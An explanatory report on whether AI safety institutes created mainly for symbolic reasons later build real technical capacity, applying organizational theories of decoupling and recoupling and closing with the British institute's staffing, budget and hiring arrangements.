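# Do AI safety institutes founded mainly as symbols later gain real technical capacity?

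## What is an AI safety institute, and when is one only symbolic?

An AI safety institute is a government body, or a body that a government designates, whose stated task is to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. More than ten governments now have an institute or have given the role to an existing office. Some institutes began with few technical staff, little computing power and no early access to companies' models, which raises the suspicion that their governments wanted the prestige of an institute more than the testing. A body founded for show can later develop the ability to do its stated task, and the question is whether any AI safety institute has done so.

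### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early institutes that the British, American and Japanese governments set up. These institutes are part of government, employ technical staff, and have no regulatory powers. They cannot block an AI model's release, and they depend on developers' cooperation for access before release. They do research, work on standards and deal with their foreign counterparts, and evaluation is part of all three.

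A safety evaluation tests what a model can do in areas where its abilities could be dangerous. By May 2024 the British institute had tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether they could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users' prompts could get around their safeguards. These tests require people to write the tasks and judge the answers, processors to run the model, and often the developer's permission to test a version unavailable to ordinary customers.

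One variant of the safety institute is the European Union's AI Office, which does much of the same work but is also a regulator, with enforcement powers over the companies whose models it examines.

### How the model spread

The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 2 November 2023, as the first global summit on AI safety closed at Bletchley Park, ministers made the taskforce permanent. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the new institute as the world's first and named the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

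After the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted that governments tended to time such announcements for summits. By that October they counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one. The four newer ones were the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. Singapore had repurposed an existing research center, and they could not tell whether its work had changed. Canada had given no public updates. The first three had all announced plans for evaluations, but only the British institute had published significant results.

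On 21 November 2024, ten members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network called its members "technical organisations" but also referred to "institutes and offices", since a government could join without having an institute (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan, 2025) puts members without an institute in a separate category. The mission statement sets out four areas of work (research, testing, guidance and inclusion), and under each the members "plan" to do something "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". This wording is ordinary in diplomatic drafting, and it does not commit any member to running a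 test.

The British and American institutes later changed their names. In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Kore and Dhawan saw this as a real narrowing of its scope, since the new remit left out bias and freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

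The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on evaluating models, which the British institute, AISI, described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

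Within a year of Bletchley, governments with very different resources had adopted the same organizational form, often at events where other governments were watching. Sociologists have a theory about what tends to happen after a form spreads this way.

### Decoupling

The theory goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which distinguishes an organization's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure consists of offices, posts and programs, together with the goals that are supposed to tie them together. Contrary to the standard view at the time, Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations often adopt such structures for reasons other than coordinating the work.

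Meyer and Rowan argued that modern societies come to regard certain structures as the proper, rational answer to certain problems, such as a personnel department in a company or the latest equipment in a hospital. An organization that adopts the approved structure gains legitimacy, and with it resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the structure improves the work. But general rules fit particular tasks badly, and anyone who inspected the work closely would see the mismatch. Organizations therefore keep the structure visible, leave the work to informal arrangements, and avoid examining results closely. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of structure from work decoupling. One effect they expected was that organizations in the same field would have similar formal structures but differ widely in practice.

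They also described its symptoms. Goals become vague, and managers focus on activity instead of results, so a hospital counts the patients it treats and pays less attention to how many it cures. Performance data disappear, and inspections become ceremonial. In an AI safety institute, the equivalent would be an annual report that lists workshops, guides and partnerships but not which models the staff tested or what they found.

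Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling was most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge an organization's product. They named research units and government bureaucracies as examples, and an AI safety institute is both. A minister can see that an institute exists and that its director spoke in San Francisco, but judging whether its staff tested a model well takes roughly the expertise the government founded the institute to acquire.

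An institute can be symbolic without anyone acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence surrounding a ceremonial structure "is in no way fraudulent", and that people who believe in it often work hard behind the scenes to make it function. An institute's staff and minister may be sincere even if nobody there can run a test.

### Two different gaps

Thirty-five years later, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of gap. They argued that scholars had concentrated on the gap between policy and practice, where an organization does not do what it says it does. Scholars had neglected the gap between means and ends, where an organization does what it says but this does little to achieve its goal.

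*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) calls the policy-practice gap "symbolic adoption" and the means-ends gap "symbolic implementation". Symbolic adoption can come from a lack of will or a lack of capacity. An institute would fit this label if it had a mandate to test models but no staff to do the testing. Symbolic implementation would describe an institute that evaluates every major model before release and sends the developer a careful report, after which the developer releases the model as planned. The second institute would have ample technical capacity but might not make anyone safer.

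Bromley and Powell thought the means-ends gap was becoming the more common of the two, because demands for accountability push organizations to carry out what they have announced. They expected this gap to make internal structures more complicated, lead to constant reform, and divert resources from core goals. The renamings of 2025 and 2026 could be seen as constant reform, but new governments and political priorities explain them at least as well.

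An observer can find the policy-practice gap by comparing an institute's mandate with its staff, equipment and output, all of which leave some trace. Finding the means-ends gap requires judging what developers would have done without the institute, and the public record seldom has enough evidence for that. Whether a symbolic institute has gained technical capacity is therefore a question about the policy-practice gap, and an institute could close that gap completely without narrowing the means-ends gap.

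### What technical capacity consists of

Technical capacity means evaluators, compute and developer access that an institute can use on its own account. An evaluator is a staff member who can design and run tests of an AI model. Compute is the processors and cloud time on which the institute runs models. Developer access is permission from an AI company to test a model beyond what the public can do, for instance before release or with some safeguards switched off. The French institute, INESIA, gives a similar list in guidance that AISI summarized in 2026, which says evaluators have to ration time, compute, access and expertise.

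Evaluators, developer access and compute are each of limited use without the other two. Evaluators without developer access can test only what any customer can test. An access agreement is of little use to an institute with no evaluators, and without compute even good evaluators can only test small models or run short tests.

Governments report on all three in ways that obscure how far each has progressed, so it helps to separate the stages. A minister may announce a resource that the treasury has not funded, the treasury may fund posts that stay vacant, and a company may sign an agreement under which no test ever takes place.

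| | Announced | Funded | In place | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A hiring target | Salaries in a budget | Staff in post who can design and run tests | Tests those staff ran |
| Compute | A planned cluster or cloud program | A budget line or a contract | Processor hours the institute can draw on | Models it ran on them |
| Developer access | A company's public pledge | Money for secure handling of unreleased models | A signed agreement | A test that the public could not have done |

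In a progress report of February 2024, the British AI Safety Institute properly distinguished its current staff from its hiring target. It counted 23 technical researchers in post and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

Published test results are the best single piece of evidence of technical capacity, because an institute can hardly produce them without evaluators and compute. Whether they also show developer access depends on the model tested. The US center, for example, has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the model as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. The assessment is therefore evidence that the center has evaluators and compute, but not that American developers give it early access to their models.

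Published results also understate how much work an institute does. Institutes keep some methods confidential so that developers cannot train models to pass, and some findings are too dangerous to publish. Developers' own documents can supply part of what is missing. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found no account from the American institute of its evaluation work, and the evidence they cited that the work had begun was Anthropic's announcement of a new model. Developers also have less reason than the institute to exaggerate how much testing it did, although they do have a reason to mention the testing, because a government test makes a product look responsible.

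### An invented example

Headcount is the figure that institutes publish most readily, but it is a poor guide to technical capacity. Suppose an institute grows from 30 people to 60 in two years while its full-time evaluators go from 4 to 6. It could accurately announce that its staff had doubled, even though the number of evaluators rose by only 50% and their share of the staff fell from about 13% to 10%.

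The difference lies in who the 30 newcomers are. Two are full-time evaluators. Ten are university researchers who each work half a day a week for the institute, which together equals one full-time post. Fourteen are civil servants on loan from ministries, who handle briefings, procurement and preparations for the next summit. The remaining four manage a contract with a software company that built and runs the institute's testing tool.

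How the part-timers should be counted depends on what they do. If all ten spend their half-days on testing, the institute has the equivalent of 7 full-time evaluators, and testing staff have grown by 75%. If they sit on an advisory board and comment on drafts, the growth stays at 50%. Both figures are lower than the headline figure.

The contract, by contrast, can make the institute look more capable than it is. If the institute publishes the tool's results under its own name, it will appear to have a larger testing team than it employs. This may be a sensible way to buy tests, but the skill belongs to the company. If the contract lapses or a new kind of model makes the tool obsolete, the institute's six evaluators will have to replace the work of the company's engineers.

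Headcount can also mislead by falling while technical capacity grows. If the fourteen secondees leave and the institute hires eight full-time evaluators, its staff falls from 60 to 54 while its full-time evaluators increase from 6 to 14.

### Why a yes-or-no survey cannot see growth

Some international comparisons use a measure that, unlike headcount, stays the same when an institute changes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Its researchers answered Yes or No to the factual criteria that make up each indicator. Criterion 1.2.4 is whether a country has established "a national AI safety institute or equivalent specialist body".

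A country that founded an institute in 2024 with three officials and no computers would get a Yes. If the institute then hired forty evaluators and tested every major model before release, the answer would still be Yes. The conference plans to publish the series every year, but annual data would not show this growth, because a country's answer on this criterion can change only when it founds or abolishes an institute. The criterion does not capture decline either. The US center still existed in November 2026, when the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

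Other criteria in the assessment come closer to measuring capacity but still don't measure it. Criterion 1.3.3 is met if a government has publicly disclosed dedicated funding for AI governance, which can include money for an institute, in any amount. Criterion 2.3.1 is met if domestic institutions have published results from red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The sources for this criterion include companies' own model documentation, so a country with a busy AI industry can earn a Yes even if its institute tests nothing. A country can also earn credit in several places just for having an institute, because other criteria cover having a national safety research institution and belonging to the international network. This gives governments an incentive to found an institute whether or not it does technical work, which is the kind of incentive Meyer and Rowan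 described.

The World Internet Conference studied the readiness of whole countries, so it would be unfair to fault it for not measuring something outside that scope. It declines to rank the countries, and for criteria about implementation its researchers required records of action, not just the adoption of a rule. One of its aggregate results fits the idea of decoupling, which predicts that structures will be more common than technical work. Countries reached the top two of five tiers in 51% of the assessments of institutions and organization, but in 34% of those of technical safety and evaluation. I would not rely on this comparison, because the conditions for those tiers differ from one indicator to the next.

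Bromley and colleagues faced the same problem with nonprofits and dealt with it by asking more questions. They interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked whether each produced a strategy or planning document. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first. If the interviewers had stopped there, they would have recorded 93 cases of strategic planning. They also asked who took part, how often, what had prompted the plan and how it helped, and found that the documents people called strategic plans differed enormously, as did the ways people used them. For AI safety institutes, the follow-up questions are how many evaluators they employ, what compute they can use, which developers have given them access, and which models they have tested, with a date for each answer.

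### The rule for judging cases

Recoupling means later closing the gap between an organization's formal structure and its practice. In this report, an institute counts as recoupled only if it had little technical capacity at the start and later did its own testing.

An institute is thin if, at its founding, it had few or no evaluators on staff and was not yet using compute or developer access of its own. This condition excludes institutes that were capable from the start. For example, if a government hires thirty researchers, founds an institute around them and then hires a hundred more, that institute never had a symbolic phase.

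An institute does its own testing if its staff have designed or run tests of an AI model and judged the results, and some record of this exists. They can use borrowed software, since evaluators everywhere share tools, but a test carried out entirely by a paid contractor does not count. A joint exercise with other institutes counts only if the institute's own staff ran part of it. A guide to testing, a seat in the international network, a bigger budget, a new name or a signed access agreement does not count, because an institute can have all of these without ever examining a model.

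The rule relies strictly on the public record, so it will sometimes give the wrong answer for institutes that work in secret. If an institute has evaluators and access but has published nothing, and no developer mentions its tests, then recoupling is unproven. Calling the institute symbolic would require positive evidence that its posts are unfilled or its agreements unused.

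## How do organizations that exist mainly on paper come to do the work?

Meyer and Rowan described decoupling as a stable arrangement, but later sociologists doubted that it could last. In 1996 Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker asked how a structure could keep its symbolic power when everyone knew that it barely affected what people did. In 2006 Peer Fiss and Edward Zajac suggested that organizations can keep up decoupling only for a limited time, because outsiders come to demand full compliance and insiders start to see themselves differently. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) built on these objections and argued that decoupling may be only a passing phase.

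The evidence that organizations founded mainly as symbols later do real work comes mostly from close studies of single organizations or industries. These studies are useful for showing how the change happened, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

### An agency, a school and seventy banks

The organization in this research most similar to an AI safety institute is a government agency in a post-communist state. András Tilcsik studied its budgeting in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a qualitative case study. The agency had formally adopted a rule-based budgeting procedure, but its officials kept dividing up the money in other ways. It still needed people to run the formal procedure, and the people it recruited believed in it. As the make-up of the staff changed, the agency came to use the procedure in practice. Vo, Culié and Mounoud note in *Microfoundations of decoupling* (2016)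 that Tilcsik called the people who ended this decoupling of formal procedure from actual practice "the reformists".

In the urban US elementary school that Tim Hallett observed for two years for his ethnography *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), the pressure to change came from a new principal. The school had long accepted accountability, the idea that schools should answer for measurable results, as official policy, but teachers ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. The principal began to enforce the policy in the classroom. According to Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), teachers and administrators then brought their daily work back into line with the policy, and in the process a policy that looked rational on paper took on an irrational meaning, which the teachers called "turmoil".

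Haack and colleagues studied how the banking industry adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for judging the social and environmental risks of dams, mines, power plants and similar projects. In the early 2000s, environmental groups campaigned against four large banks for financing projects such as logging and palm oil production. Those four and six others launched the principles in June 2003, and by September 2011, 70 institutions had adopted them. One campaigner told the researchers that a press release was enough to sign up. In confidential interviews, people said that some signatories invented risk grades such as "B+" to keep projects out of the strictest grade, A, and that others relabeled project finance as corporate finance, which the principles did not cover. An employee of one signatory had met another signatory that was surprised to hear it needed to train its project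 finance staff about the environment.

Haack and colleagues conducted 42 interviews with 34 people between 2009 and 2011 and collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. They coded 3,921 fragments of storytelling in those documents and mapped which stories clustered in which years. Up to 2006, the banks talked mostly about how many institutions had signed and why signing was good business, while campaigners complained about easy entry and greenwashing. From 2007, the banks increasingly talked about implementation and transparency, which had been their critics' subjects. Haack and colleagues call this process "moral entrapment". A bank that has publicly accepted a standard finds it embarrassing to fall short, so it promises to do better, and its promises gradually bind it to the standard in a "creeping commitment".

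This is good evidence of what the banks said but much weaker evidence of what they did. Many of the new statements were in the future tense, and Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of decoupling, or of a change in it, inside any individual bank. Their statistics also can't show that the criticism caused the change of tone. A campaigner said that the banks usually resist a demand and then, some years later, produce something similar, "but very much watered down; for example, a working group or so".

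The banks that refused to sign provide more persuasive evidence. Several people told the researchers that these banks stayed out because the principles "may get out of control". A bank that saw no downside to signing would have had little reason to give up the good publicity. Some banks may have used this worry as a respectable excuse, but it would have made little sense as an excuse if everyone in the industry thought the standard was only symbolic.

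Insiders and campaigners also said that the standard led banks to bring in sustainability specialists, and that these specialists then pushed for changes well beyond project finance. This is close to Tilcsik's finding, and one employee who handled compliance said that such staff have "something like a mediating role" between campaigners and bankers. This account was common in interviews but appeared only twice in the documents. Banks may not want to publicize that they employ internal activists, and sustainability specialists may like to tell the story because it flatters them.

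### Structures that stayed hollow

James Westphal and Edward Zajac found a less hopeful pattern in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). They studied large American companies that announced share repurchases, in which a company buys back its own stock. Investors tend to welcome such plans, but announcing one does not oblige a company to buy anything, and many companies did not follow through. Companies were less likely to follow through if their chief executive had more power over the board, if they had previously adopted policies without carrying them out, or if they had ties to other companies that had done so.

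That last result is a reason to doubt that an international network will strengthen its weaker members. Companies with ties to one another learned from each other that an announcement could be enough, and governments that meet several times a year can learn the same thing. Westphal and Zajac also compared many companies, some of which carried out their plans and some of which did not, while Tilcsik and Hallett each followed one organization in which the gap between policy and practice closed. Someone who read only the recoupling studies would overestimate how often that gap closes.

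Vo and colleagues observed that researchers had usually seen the employees of a symbolic structure either as "ceremonial props", whose positions exist for decoration, or as champions who make the structure real. As an example of props, they cite Michael Lounsbury's 2001 study of recycling at American colleges. At colleges where employees had taken on recycling as an extra duty, they showed little interest in it, and the program amounted to a few blue bins scattered around campus.

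Vo and colleagues studied a multinational company with 40,000 employees. In 2001 it made an acquisition that helped double its size, and consultants advised it to reassure financial analysts by adopting knowledge management, then a fashionable set of methods for sharing expertise among staff. The company appointed a chief knowledge officer and 14 knowledge managers, many of them part-time, and redesigned two internal websites where employees were supposed to share what they knew. One of the researchers spent a day at the company every two weeks from 2004 to 2008, about a hundred days in total. She attended meetings, visited plants, and at the end interviewed seven of the knowledge managers at length.

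Few employees ever used the websites. In 2006 top management abolished the post of chief knowledge officer and turned to cutting costs and improving security. The knowledge managers kept their jobs, and the websites stayed up. All seven interviewees suffered from stress. Vo and colleagues sort their experiences into four types: trapped missionaries, recognized opportunists, disoriented escapees and safe servants.

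The researcher had chosen the seven most committed knowledge managers she could reach, so their failure suggests that belief in the task is not enough to make a formal structure work. The outcome at Tilcsik's agency seems to have differed because the believers there prepared the budgets and could start following the budgeting rules themselves, while a knowledge manager cannot make 40,000 colleagues write up what they know.

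### Ethics staff in technology companies

Shortly before the first AI safety institutes existed, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) extended this line of research to AI. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they examined whether the ethics teams that technology companies had set up after years of public criticism were changing any products. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former members of responsible AI teams, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Many people refused an interview, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and four of those who agreed would not be recorded.

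The interviewees described engineers and product managers who were mostly agreeable and said they were happy to help, but the ethics staff lacked authority and resources. Their companies organized work around product launches, so objections that might delay a launch were likely to go unaddressed. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and it is hard to measure a harm that never happened. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done. Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade people one at a time to follow policies the company had already announced.

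Employees who raised problems then risked their own standing, with no office or rule to support them. Ali and colleagues found this especially damaging for people from marginalized backgrounds. The sample is small and probably skewed, since the people with the strictest agreements, and perhaps the most to lose, did not talk. The study also describes the industry as it was in 2022. Still, it documents the harm to the specialists inside, which the story of the Trojan horse leaves out.

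Together these studies suggest four ways a structure that exists on paper might begin to do the work. Each leaves different signs in an AI safety institute.

### Recruits who believe in the task

Suppose a government wants an AI safety institute mainly as a symbol. It still has to staff the institute, and if none of the staff can discuss model testing, this will be obvious at the first international meeting. So it hires a few evaluators. They took the job to test models, and their professional reputations depend on doing so. They test whatever models they can get access to, ask for more computing power, and recommend former colleagues for vacancies. As their share of the staff grows, testing becomes the institute's routine work.

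This sequence can break at several points. The government can fill the posts with generalists, or give testing to existing officials as an extra duty, as happened with recycling in Lounsbury's study. The evaluators may get no money for computing, or they may leave for AI companies, which usually pay better.

If recruits who believe in the institute's mission are the cause, we would expect evaluators to arrive before its budget and mandate grow. The first tests should be in the fields those evaluators came from. For example, an institute whose first technical recruit worked on language should begin by testing language, even if the minister announced other priorities at the launch. Some of the early recruits should later hold senior posts. Testing that began only after a large budget increase, with no earlier change in staff, would count against this explanation. An institute that employed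 several evaluators for two or three years and still tested nothing would be even stronger evidence against it.

### Outsiders who hold an institute to its words

The banks' case suggests how outside pressure could work. If an institute says publicly that it tests advanced models, a critic can compare that claim with the record and ask which models it has tested. The institute could deny a problem, but promising to improve is easier. If the promise is specific, later critics can check whether the institute kept it, and the institute's own staff can cite it when they make their case to the finance ministry.

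Journalists, legislators and researchers can all criticize an institute that exists mainly on paper, but another institute may be more effective at pushing it to do the work. If a partner proposes a joint test, the institute can't respond with only a press release, because it needs someone to run half of the test.

If this mechanism is at work, a critic or partner should first demand something specific, the institute should then promise it, and the institute should later deliver roughly what was asked for. If critics demand tests of cyberattack capabilities and the institute sets up an advisory board instead, it has done what the banks did with their working group, and that would count against the mechanism. So would an institute renewing the same promise every year, or having begun testing before anyone complained.

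A deeper objection is that the outsiders may not want real capacity either. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) challenge the usual assumption that policymakers who promote a practice believe in it and expect others to take it seriously. If they are right, a government that urges its partners to found institutes may be content with a name and a contact person. The environmental groups in the banks' case did mean what they said, and in 2004 they founded a network, BankTrack, to monitor the banks. Pressure on an institute should therefore matter only where the people applying it check what the institute does.

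Haack and colleagues view the same case more generously. They think easy entry helped the Equator Principles by bringing in many banks that then found themselves bound by their own promises, and they suggest tolerating some decoupling for a while. By that reasoning, the international network was right to admit governments that had no institute. But the researchers had no strict standard to compare with the lax one. The companies Westphal and Zajac studied also made easy promises, and many felt no obligation to keep them.

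### A crisis that makes the gap costly

According to the argument from crisis, an institute that cannot test models does a government little harm until something goes wrong. Then a model causes serious harm, or a developer releases one that alarms ministers, and ministers ask the institute for an assessment it cannot give. Because the institute's weakness now harms the government, it finds money, staff and perhaps legal powers within weeks.

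Ali and colleagues note that sociologists of institutions see two main sources of organizational change: outside "jolts" like these and people within the organization. The case studies, however, give the crisis mechanism less support than one might expect. The campaigns of the early 2000s were a crisis for the four banks, which responded by signing a standard, and complaints that they were not implementing it followed. At the company Vo and colleagues studied, the 2001 acquisition was also a shock, and it produced the hollow structure. When priorities changed five years later, management abolished the structure's only senior post.

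A crisis puts pressure on a government to respond visibly, and the quickest way to do that is to found or rename something. A new name or committee soon after an incident is therefore no evidence that crises lead institutes to build technical capacity. Better evidence would be that the institute hired or borrowed evaluators to test for the danger the incident exposed, and that they ran those tests within months. It would count against this mechanism if the institute was already growing just as fast before the incident, or if the extra money disappeared once press coverage faded.

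### A leader who enforces the rule

In the school Hallett studied, the policy had formally existed for years before a principal decided to apply it. The equivalent in an institute would be a new director, or a minister, who takes the mandate literally, asks every month which models the staff have tested, and replaces people who have no answer. A director can set the staff's tasks, which a critic can't, and doesn't have to win over colleagues one by one, as an ordinary recruit would.

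If this mechanism operates, testing should start soon after a change of leadership, with much the same staff and budget as before. There should also be signs of strain, such as departures, complaints and the cancellation of other kinds of projects. If a new director arrives with a grant for forty evaluators, any testing that follows is weak evidence for the effect of leadership, because the grant could explain it. If several energetic directors came and went without the institute running a test, that would count against the mechanism.

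Leaders can also enforce only the appearance of compliance. In *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, Duncan and Everitt studied principals whose state required them to evaluate their teachers. To spare the teachers stress, the principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show" for the formal evaluation, and sometimes helped them do it. The lesson that day followed district policy but differed from how the teachers commonly taught the rest of the year. Duncan and Everitt call this "instantiated recoupling" because policy and practice match only for the occasion.

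An institute could do the same for a summit, running one respectable test, presenting it on stage, and then going back to writing guides. A single published result would therefore satisfy a strict reading of the rule for recoupling and still be misleading. Results suggest routine work if they follow developers' release dates, which an institute cannot choose, and a performance if they appear only around summits and budget hearings.

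These mechanisms will overlap. The compliance employee in Haack and colleagues' study believed in the campaigners' demands and brought them into the bank, so outside pressure worked through someone on the staff. An institute with no evaluators has nobody to do that, so a press officer will answer questions about its tests. If this is right, the same criticism should have more effect on an institute with two or three evaluators than on one with none, and the most symbolic institutes would be the hardest to pressure into doing the work.

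### Turmoil and reversal

Recoupling can provoke opposition. The teachers Hallett studied experienced it as the loss of routines that had worked for them, and many turned against the principal. The online reference work Encyclopedia.pub gives the example of a company that starts to take its diversity policy seriously. Established employees may object that the new practices are unfair, while the people they were meant to help may find them unsatisfactory. The organization can end up with less legitimacy than it had when the policy existed only on paper.

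An institute that starts testing can antagonize people in similar ways. Officials who joined to write guidance find that evaluators now set the priorities. A developer that welcomed publicity with the director may be less happy about a report on how easily its safeguards failed. The minister may also find that the institute's work produces bad news about a company the government is trying to attract. Such friction is therefore weak evidence that the institute is doing real work, though a badly run office will have friction too.

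The change can also be reversed. The evidence for this is more indirect, because neither Tilcsik nor Hallett set out to learn how long the new practice would last, but the mechanisms imply it. If a few recruits brought about the change, it can be undone when they leave, and a rule that depends on one leader's enforcement may lapse under the next. Ali and colleagues' interviewees lost contacts and knowledge each time their company reorganized its teams, even where no manager had decided against ethics. In the company that Vo and colleagues observed, management withdrew its support but left the structure in place, so an outsider would have seen little difference between 2005 and 2008.

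### From schools and banks to a small state body

Tilcsik, Hallett, Haack and colleagues, and Vo and colleagues published before the first AI safety institute existed, and Ali and colleagues studied companies. Applying their findings to institutes is therefore an extrapolation, which is riskier for some kinds of technical capacity than for others.

The main difference is that an institute depends on developers for access to their models. The principal had authority over the classrooms, and the agency could follow its budgeting rules without asking anyone. An institute with money can likewise hire evaluators and rent computing power, but without regulatory powers it can't compel developers to give it access, however committed its staff or strict its director. Companies also have their own reasons for choosing one institute over another, such as a large market, a government they want to please,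 or evaluators who will find something useful. Recoupling driven from inside should therefore show up first in tests of models that anyone can download or buy, and only later, if at all, in access before release. An institute that tests public models but has no access before release may have done everything within its power.

The knowledge managers are therefore a closer parallel than the budget officials, at least on access, because they too depended on people who had no obligation to cooperate. Even outside testers who get access may change little. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that were not carried out. Better testing alone will not close this gap between means and ends.

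New recruits can change the character of a small institute faster than they could change a large organization such as a bank, because two evaluators make up a fifth of an office of ten. If those two leave, the institute loses a fifth of its staff, and the ministry that hosts it can quietly keep it smaller by not filling the vacancies.

The pressure on institutes is probably weaker than it was on the banks. BankTrack linked 36 campaigning groups that monitored what banks financed, and a campaign could stop a project and cost the lenders money. Few people outside the field would notice if a national institute tested nothing for a year, and the government that funds it may be satisfied that it exists. But the AI safety technical community is small, and its members move between institutes, companies and universities, so the people an idle institute hopes to hire may quickly learn that it is idle.

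An institute may also start with little capacity because it lacks money or needs time to hire. *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is?* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues, 2025) compares new social policies with changes in administrative budgets in 15 European countries from 1990 to 2020. It starts from the observation that government programs often fail because the people who must carry them out receive too little money and too few staff. A minister may sincerely want tests but fail to persuade the treasury to fund them. Every new public body also needs time to write job descriptions, clear its recruits and buy equipment. If the founding documents already funded thirty evaluators and the institute filled the posts over eighteen months, it grew as planned, and no theory of recoupling is needed to explain that growth. The theory is needed only when an institute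 outgrows its original plan or leaves funded posts empty.

It is also too early to conclude much from an institute that has not changed. Haack and colleagues saw the banks' language shift in about the fourth year after the principles were launched, and language is easier to change than practice. By late 2026 the oldest AI safety institutes are three years old. If an institute founded in 2024 has no technical work to show, that is some evidence that its government wanted only the name, but at the same stage the banks were still counting how many had signed the principles.

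## How did the British institute build its capacity, and was it ever symbolic?

The British institute had money, technical staff and a prime minister's backing almost from the start, so it is a poor example of an institute that began as a symbol and later gained real capacity. It is more useful as a comparison, because its history gives an idea of how fast a government can build technical capacity if it funds the work, and of which part of that capacity outsiders can take away.

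### Staff and money

The taskforce that became the institute started with £100 million in April 2023. Its staff began evaluating advanced models that November, the month of the Bletchley summit, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025).

The 2024 figures in this table come from dated summaries on the AI Security Institute's website. The 2026 figures come from the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the institute (DSIT, 2026).

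| | Technical staff | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 23 researchers | First tests of models before release |
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers | First published results |
| March 2026 | More than 100 | More than 30 of the most advanced models tested in all |

Technical staff therefore more than quadrupled in about two years. They include evaluators, people who build the institute's research software, and people who look for ways to make models safer. They make up roughly half of the workforce. The Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, gives a total of about 200, including policy, operations and national security staff. A month earlier, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the number of employees at about 100, which probably includes only technical staff.

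Funding has grown less than the staff's workload. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its budget at £66 million a year. DSIT has set aside £240 million for it over the four financial years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. The two figures may not cover the same costs, because the £240 million comes from the department's research budget and the institute could have other income. If they do, the institute faces a small cut even before inflation.

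### Hiring outside the usual rules

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service posts through fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two bodies used this exception. The Commission piloted "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people for specified kinds of role if it gave them technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, raised the limit as the institute's reporting improved, and later offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

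The drawback of this route is that the appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's (2025) list of exceptions for mid-2025 includes a research engineer and a technical engagement lead at the institute, each on a 24-month term. An institute that hires this way has to keep recruiting, or find permanent posts for people, to stay the same size.

It also pays more than the civil service usually would. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers that was online in August 2026, offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles it. The institute still pays less than private companies do, as Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri note in their generally admiring critique, *Britain’s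 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). According to its careers page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, while other recruits must meet the usual nationality rules.

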